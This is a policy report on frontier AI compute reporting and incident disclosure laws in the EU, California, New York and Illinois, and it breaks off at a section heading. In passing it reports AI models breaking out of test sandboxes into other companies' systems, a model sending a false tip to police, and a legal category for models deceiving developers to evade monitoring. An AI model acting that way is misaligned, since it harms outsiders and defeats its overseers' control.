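# The duties of frontier AI developers under compute reporting, incident disclosure and AI tax laws

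## What the reporting laws are and what a duty to comply means

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Since 2025, laws in the European Union and in three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have begun to require these companies to tell governments and the public about the dangers of their models. Depending on the place, a company must publish how it manages the worst risks, report certain incidents within days, disclose facts about itself and its models, and pay towards the cost of supervision.

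Such laws exist because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about a risky technology. A developer tests a model before outsiders use it, watches how it behaves inside the company, and sees the first signs of a problem. Everyone else mostly learns what the developer chooses to publish. California's legislators gave this reason for acting in the opening findings of the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

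### Whom the laws cover

Legislators chose to identify the most powerful models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and later rounds of training count towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model above that threshold or has started a training run intended to exceed it, so a company can come under the law before its model is finished. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

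A company's duties depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, which the law defines mostly by injury or death. Only a large frontier developer must also write and publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and keep the state informed about the risks of models it uses in-house.

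Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and falls in a company's share price. It also excludes harm that adds up over many smaller incidents. If ten thousand fraudsters each used a model to steal $200,000, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

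Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, does not trigger a transparency report under SB 53, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company could therefore use its strongest model for its own research for months without publishing such a report about it. The law partly closes this gap by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so officials may learn of a danger inside a company without the public finding out.

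New York and Illinois adopted these definitions almost word for word. The EU's AI Act uses different terms. It applies to "providers" who place a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market, and it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models above the threshold must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so a mid-sized developer with no duties under California's law can still have heavy ones under the AI Act.

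| Law | Who it covers | When it applies | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers placing such models on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026; models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
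| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Since January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities | From January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
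| Illinois SB 315 | Same tests | From January 1, 2027; safety framework and yearly audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI reporting law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York passed its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in 2025, then amended it to follow the Californian model more closely. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

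The Illinois law starts in two stages. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

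The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is that a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois and New York, unlike California, also require a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed one and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's offices, contact persons and major owners (for a private company, everyone with a stake of 5% or more). It must be renewed every two years under the New York bill (New York State Senate, 2026) and every year in Illinois.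 The requirement is a little like a licence, since operating without a current statement is unlawful, but neither statute lists any safety test that a company must pass before it files.

Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine argue that the three states have in practice set a national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. That seems right for companies above both thresholds, and it makes the lack of a federal law matter less.

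### Where federal law stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no comparable law. In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage states from passing their own with an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow legislation but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker, when signing the Illinois bill, said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to.

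The nearest thing to a federal law is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored chiefly by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they had circulated a much broader draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act went to a House committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Supporters said in a statement from Representative Obernolte's office that the bill ties coverage to heavy spending on AI research and development, so as to spare smaller companies. The text as introduced, Representative Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines that spending broadly. It counts money that goes to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however a company books it. A developer with modest revenue and a large research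 budget could meet such a test while staying below the states' $500 million revenue line.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again. The next Congress may well ask more of developers. Democrats won both chambers in November, and both candidates for Senate Democratic leader are under pressure to present a plan for AI. In a letter to the two candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was moving too slowly and proposed a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

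All three state laws let regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

### Three questions about complying

Arguments about these laws tend to mix three questions: what the law requires, whether a company is morally bound to do it because the law requires it, and which proposed laws a developer should accept or support.

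Lawyers determine what the law requires by reading statutes, regulations and cases. A legal duty exists if a valid law imposes it, whether or not the law is wise.

Philosophers call the supposed moral duty to obey the law *political obligation*. It is odd in that it is meant to hold because of the law's authority, whatever the merits of the act. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Lying about that would be wrong even if California had no statute. But nobody has a natural duty to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months rather than every five. If a company is morally bound to the three-month schedule, the obligation has to come from the law itself, or from something the law brings about, such as officials planning their work around the reports. Much of what the reporting laws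 demand is of this sort, including deadlines, thresholds and forms, so the question of political obligation comes up constantly in this field, and a company cannot settle it just by saying that it cares about safety.

A company acts as a participant in politics when it decides which laws to support. On June 2, 2026, the day after a White House order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's proposal for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Publishing such a plan is political advocacy rather than compliance with a law. Critics can ask whether the company's arguments are honest, whether the law it wants would serve the public, and whether that law would burden its rivals more than itself, but these questions are separate from whether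 it files its reports on time.

Suppose a developer with $300 million in revenue has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and the company loses control of the model in a way that injures a technician. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, though, and this company is below the revenue line, so it has a clear legal duty to report but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't. Managers who think only about penalties will see no reason to report. If there is a moral duty to obey the law, that duty gives them a reason, and they may have one even if there isn't, since a warning might spare someone else the same injury. The managers can consistently file the report and, on the same day, sincerely argue in Sacramento that the legislature should exempt companies of their size.

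### Laws, promises and company policies

Before 2025, the law did not require most of what frontier developers disclosed about safety. Some of these disclosures were based on voluntary commitments, which are public promises usually made to governments or alongside other companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Breaking such a promise may be morally wrong and may embarrass the company, but no statute required anyone to keep it.

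A company's own safety policy is weaker still, at least formally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as rules each company wrote for itself. A company can rewrite its policy when it likes, and outsiders have no obvious standing to object unless they relied on it.

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* observes that much of SB 53 legally requires what the big companies already claimed to do. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and if it fails to follow the framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. New York and Illinois have the same rule. If a framework says "we will not release a model at this risk level until outside experts have tested it", a developer that releases such a model without the testing now breaks the law in California, whereas a few years ago it would only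 have had to explain itself.

The company still decides what its framework promises, though. The statute lists ten topics that a framework must address, from cybersecurity to internal use, but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer that finds one of its rules inconvenient can change it before acting, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies also have a bad incentive to write vaguely, because a precise promise exposes them to more legal risk. Publication is some check on that, since journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and notice when one gets weaker. New York's wording may also help a little, because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. No court has yet said how much detail is enough. From 2028, auditors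 in Illinois will be able to compare a company's conduct with its framework and report any material departure, but they will have much less to go on if the framework is weak.

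## Reporting how much computing power a model was trained with

In the EU, a company must report a model's training compute to the European Commission once the total passes 10^25 FLOP or is clearly going to. In California, New York and Illinois, a company calculates its total only to learn whether the law applies to it, and none of the three states requires it to report the figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, lists everything that goes into a transparency report, from the languages a model supports to restrictions on its use. The list doesn't include compute, so a developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and one that used fifty times as many could publish very similar reports.

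### The notice to the European Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from when its model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, and to notify then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, because later fine-tuning may raise it above the threshold.

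The notice must give the amount of compute to two significant figures (for instance, 2.3 × 10^25) and explain how the company arrived at it. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to the interpretation in the guidelines, so a prudent company will follow them.

It is less clear how sure a company must be before the two weeks start. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that companies notify when they commit resources to the main training run, and asked for a clearer definition of reasonable certainty. A hard case would be a company that budgets for 9 × 10^24 operations but keeps an option to extend the run if early results look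 good. Under the guidelines, it must notify once it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which leaves much to the company's judgement.

A company can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. It has to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. Good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission thinks a company must still manage the risks of a dangerous model that has safeguards. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

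If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed many other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but The National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce those duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

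It is unclear whether the Act covers models that only the developer's own staff use. It applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, which seems to exclude such models, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming this.

### The American reporting rule that ended in 2025

The United States had its own reporting rule for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports from cloud companies with very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning these requirements into quarterly reports covering planned as well as current training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finished its rule.

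*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order showed a government can run a compute reporting system, but nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if a company had something to hide.

No federal duty has replaced it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the government before release, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes. Participating officials may learn far more about a model than they could from a FLOP figure, but only if the company agrees and only once there is a model to share. The earlier order's threshold survives in the three state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would also use it, according to the bill text from Representative Trahan's office. In each case, the threshold only determines who is covered.

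### Two ways to count

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company may use any sound method to calculate how much computing power it used to train a model. The guidelines describe two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the machines that trained it.

Counting from the design is easier. For many language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns from. The 6 comes from what happens to each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the training software works backwards through the network to correct the error.

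Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and the American thresholds.

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them for each token. If this one used a tenth, the true figure would be about 1.2 × 10^25, slightly above the EU threshold and well below the American one. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to which laws apply. The amount of training data matters just as much. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

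To count from the machines, a company multiplies four things:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, would perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained this model would have to notify the Commission but would not be a frontier developer in California. The same cluster would reach the EU threshold on day 15 and the California threshold on day 145.

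Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers. The Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples, and at that rate the 90-day run comes to 7.8 × 10^25. Partly for this reason, the guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, as long as the company gives its honest best estimate and writes down its assumptions. That margin is tolerable for a notice but would be awkward for a tax on compute. It also means that a developer whose estimate of 8 × 10^25 is acceptable to the Commission could actually have used 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in California's SB 53. The California law doesn't specify a method for estimating compute or allow a margin of error.

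### What goes into the total

Companies now train a model in several stages. After a long initial run, they fine-tune it on narrower material and put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good results. They often also train it on text that another model wrote. The total computing power can change a lot depending on which of these steps are counted.

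Under the EU's general rule, a company should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. SB 53 covers the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
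| Training of earlier weights that the developer builds on | Counts | Counts where the developer modifies an earlier foundation model |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "parent" model that teaches this one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

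The guidelines give the example of a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten. The developer must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. The exemption for safety tests is also sensible, because a company that had to count the compute it used for testing would have a reason to test less near the threshold.

SB 53 does not specify whether computing power used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's total. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training and 2 × 10^25 on generating the training text, its total under the EU's method is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, it can argue that its total is 9 × 10^25 and that it is therefore not a frontier developer. No court has ruled on the question.

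### Why legislators chose compute

Governments care about whether a model could do great harm, but there is no agreed way to measure that, so compute serves as a substitute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made what has become the standard case for it. Compute correlates with capability and risk, it can be calculated, companies know it early, and outsiders can check it. The paper concluded that compute was the most suitable metric then available for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critical primer from the model developer Cohere, grants that compute is externally verifiable and often known early.

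Timing is probably the best of these arguments. A company knows before training a model how many chips it has booked and for how long, so the Commission can hear about a powerful model months before anyone could test it. Capability tests also miss dangers that the testers didn't think to look for, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out.

Another argument is that a high threshold affects almost no developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That was a fair description of runs above 10^26 when he wrote it, but it fits the EU's threshold of 10^25 much less well. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the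 EU threshold within months.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, offers a more modest defence. Most risks rise gradually, so any sharp line will misclassify some cases near it, and legislators have to settle for a measurable quantity that tracks the danger reasonably well. On this view, critics need to show that another test would do better, not just that some models fall on the wrong side of the line.

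### Where the measure goes wrong

Some critics argue that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a model of a given ability needs less compute each year, and dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so models that are no longer near the frontier end up above it. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and the American threshold is ten times the EU's.

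Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, causes a different problem. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one 8 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, the developer must count the computation used to generate unpublished answers but not the computation used to train the large model, so the small model may stay below the 10^25 threshold even if it can do much of what the large one can. Most companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, though a company might also do it to stay under the threshold. This exclusion matters less in California, where the large model still makes the company a frontier developer. Even there, the small model needs no transparency report, and the state only encourages the company to report safety incidents that involve it.

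The objection that has gained the most ground concerns compute used after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and picks the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that all three ignore this. He suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio surely varies by task. If it is even roughly right for some dangerous task, a model trained with a tenth of the compute set by the EU threshold could be as capable at that task as one that passes the American threshold.

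*Beyond Training* also lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold, which Ansari takes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute when the model runs. The EU's counting rules largely close the first three routes, because a developer that builds on existing weights must add the compute used to produce them, but the rules do not address extra compute used when the model runs.

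For some models, scale was also never a good guide. A small model trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines describe a weather model and a chess program that each took 10^24 FLOP to train but that it would not treat as general-purpose models. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whom Ansari cites, goes further and denies that the relationship between training compute and risk is stable. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) complains that by adopting a threshold based on a single measure, the EU moved away from its own principle of technology-neutral law.

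These are good objections to treating compute as a measure of danger, but they are weaker against using it as a first filter. Heim and Koessler defended only that use, and Ansari also ends up accepting it, calling training thresholds necessary but not sufficient. It would be hard to defend a law that treated a model leniently merely because its training compute was low, or that presumed a model was dangerous without ever examining it. The AI Act avoids the second mistake by letting companies contest the presumption. How well it avoids the first depends on what the Commission can use besides compute.

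### Other tests, and moving the line

The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk, regardless of how much compute it was trained with, if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

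In principle this answers most of the objections, since a distilled model or one that reasons at length could qualify based on its capabilities, but in practice it will depend on people and time. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that its members were still deciding the scope of their first work in late November. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff. Early in 2026 the Commission also gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

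American legislators have mostly used financial thresholds instead. The sponsors of SB 53 raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The Next Web describes a July 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would apply to models that cost $100 million or more to train.

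A cost test and a compute test can classify the same training run differently. The 90-day run above used 43 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour, it would cost about $108 million, which meets the $100 million test even though the run stays well below 10^26 FLOP. Costs are easier to audit than FLOP, but money is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute. A revenue test mainly identifies firms that can afford the paperwork, so it is a good basis for exempting small firms from an annual audit but a poor one for exempting them from warning about a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not have the duties of a large developer.

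The remaining option is to keep updating the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari's paper on hardware. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. It put a review on its list for 2026, but in April Bertuzzi found that it had still not committed to an update. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

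The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review its thresholds at least every two years and would let the official raise them but not lower them. The official could therefore adjust for larger training runs but not for efficiency gains that let developers train equally dangerous models with less compute, even though the bill tells the official to consider algorithmic progress. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became as dangerous in 2028 as one trained with 10^26 is now, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

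### What a fair report would contain

It is fair to ask a developer for figures it already has. Any company that trains at this scale knows how many chips it used and for how long, and how large its model and dataset are. The EU notice requires little more: total compute to two significant figures, an explanation of the method, and an estimate before the run begins. The cost of preparing this is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on a training run. No American law requires as much, and it is hard to see a good reason why one shouldn't.

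Two additions to the report would answer the strongest objections with little extra work. A developer could name the parent of any distilled model and give the parent's training compute. It could also state how much compute it allowed the model per task when testing for dangerous capabilities, so that officials could tell whether the model might be more capable if a user gave it more compute. The regulator could use both figures to decide which models below the threshold to examine, though neither would establish how dangerous a model is.

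For this purpose, a developer shouldn't have to hand over a log of what individual users ask, or a figure more exact than the methods allow. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring each query raises much more serious privacy problems than monitoring each training run, and totals would be enough. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith and later finds that it used 1.1 × 10^25 should correct the number and send the notice. Treating the first estimate as a lie would only encourage companies to estimate less carefully.

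Developers should report the exact total to the regulator in confidence. A rival that knows a dense model's compute and size can work out how much data the company used. For example, dividing 1.2 × 10^26 operations by six times 1 trillion parameters gives 20 trillion tokens. A notice filed before training also reveals the company's plans. The public has a stronger claim to know that a model is above the threshold, and therefore subject to the stricter rules, than to know these details.

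In Europe, the natural recipient is the AI Office, which the AI Act requires to protect trade secrets. In California, large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that only staff with a specific need may read them. A developer could add its compute figures to those summaries without waiting for the legislature.

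Officials would still need a way to check the reported figures. Heim and Koessler counted verifiability among the advantages of compute, but Ansari finds that no government has an independent technical means of confirming a reported total. Cloud companies come closest to having one, because their billing records already show the number and type of chips and the hours used, which supply three of the four terms in the hardware formula. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tried it against a company that was disguising its work. Meters built into the chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread. Until then, if a developer trains in its own data centres, there is no cloud bill to check its figure against, and a regulator will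 have to rely on the company's records or send someone to inspect them.

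## Disclosing safety incidents

Compute figures can help officials decide which models to watch. Officials mostly depend on the developer to tell them when one of those models has done something dangerous, since the developer may be the only party that saw it happen. California's legislators called timely incident reports essential in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. But they defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the law did not clearly require a report when AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems in 2026.

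### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. It is any one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
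4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth category can cover an event that caused no harm. The first three require actual harm, and the second requires harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that governments would already know about a disaster of that size.

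The EU's term, "serious incident", covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and so is serious property damage far below $1 billion, but this definition also depends on harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compared the triggers in the two laws and found that only California's deception category applies before anyone has confirmed harm.

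Requiring a report only after harm occurs makes least sense when someone steals a model, because the thief may use it for months before anyone gets hurt, and the developer may never hear about the injury. The same paper argues that a report is justified before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. The theft of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons would seem to meet all three conditions. SB 53 does not require the developer to report such a theft unless it leads to an injury.

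### Deadlines and when the clock starts

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for an ordinary report.

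The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists.

| Law or proposal | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another suitable authority |
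| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The state office named in each law |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Commerce Department; in urgent cases, police |

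The code gives a company ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, presumably because a cyberattack can spread and other companies can protect themselves if they hear of it quickly.

When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how many days it allows. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident, which could mean the moment an engineer notices something odd or the moment the company's lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition of an incident. On the second reading, a slow internal review pushes the deadline back. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline would run from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

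A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Police complained of a delay of about two months, but a company that behaved this way could still meet a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery. SB 53 probably didn't require a report in this case, since the tip injured nobody. A law meant to give early warnings therefore also has to require good monitoring, or a company that monitors its models carelessly will have fewer deadlines to meet.

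### What the report contains and who may read it

A report in California needs to include only four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but isn't required to.

The European code asks for much more. The first report should cover the following, as far as the company knows:

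- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's role
- what the company has done about it
- what it recommends that officials do

Later the company must add an analysis of the root cause and any possibly related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. It sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also describes. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act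 legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a frontier developer. The office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't get the reports through a public records request. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Governor and the legislature a yearly summary without company names. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summary may have to be very vague to keep anyone from guessing which company it describes.

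### Telling the victim and the public

When a model harms an outsider, the victim, the regulator and the public need different things from the developer. The victim needs to know at once, so that it can block further access and check what is missing. The regulator needs enough detail to see whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The public needs enough information to judge whether the company is handling its models responsibly, which usually requires less technical detail and can come a little later.

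SB 53's reporting section deals almost entirely with the regulator. It doesn't require a developer to warn a company whose systems its model has entered, though other laws or contracts may. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observes that a report to the state doesn't inform the public either, and contrasts this with California's data breach law, under which a hacked company must disclose the breach.

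In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). It lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly as three separate practices. A few days earlier, the White House's AI task force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has not passed a law requiring this. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

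### The Hugging Face incident

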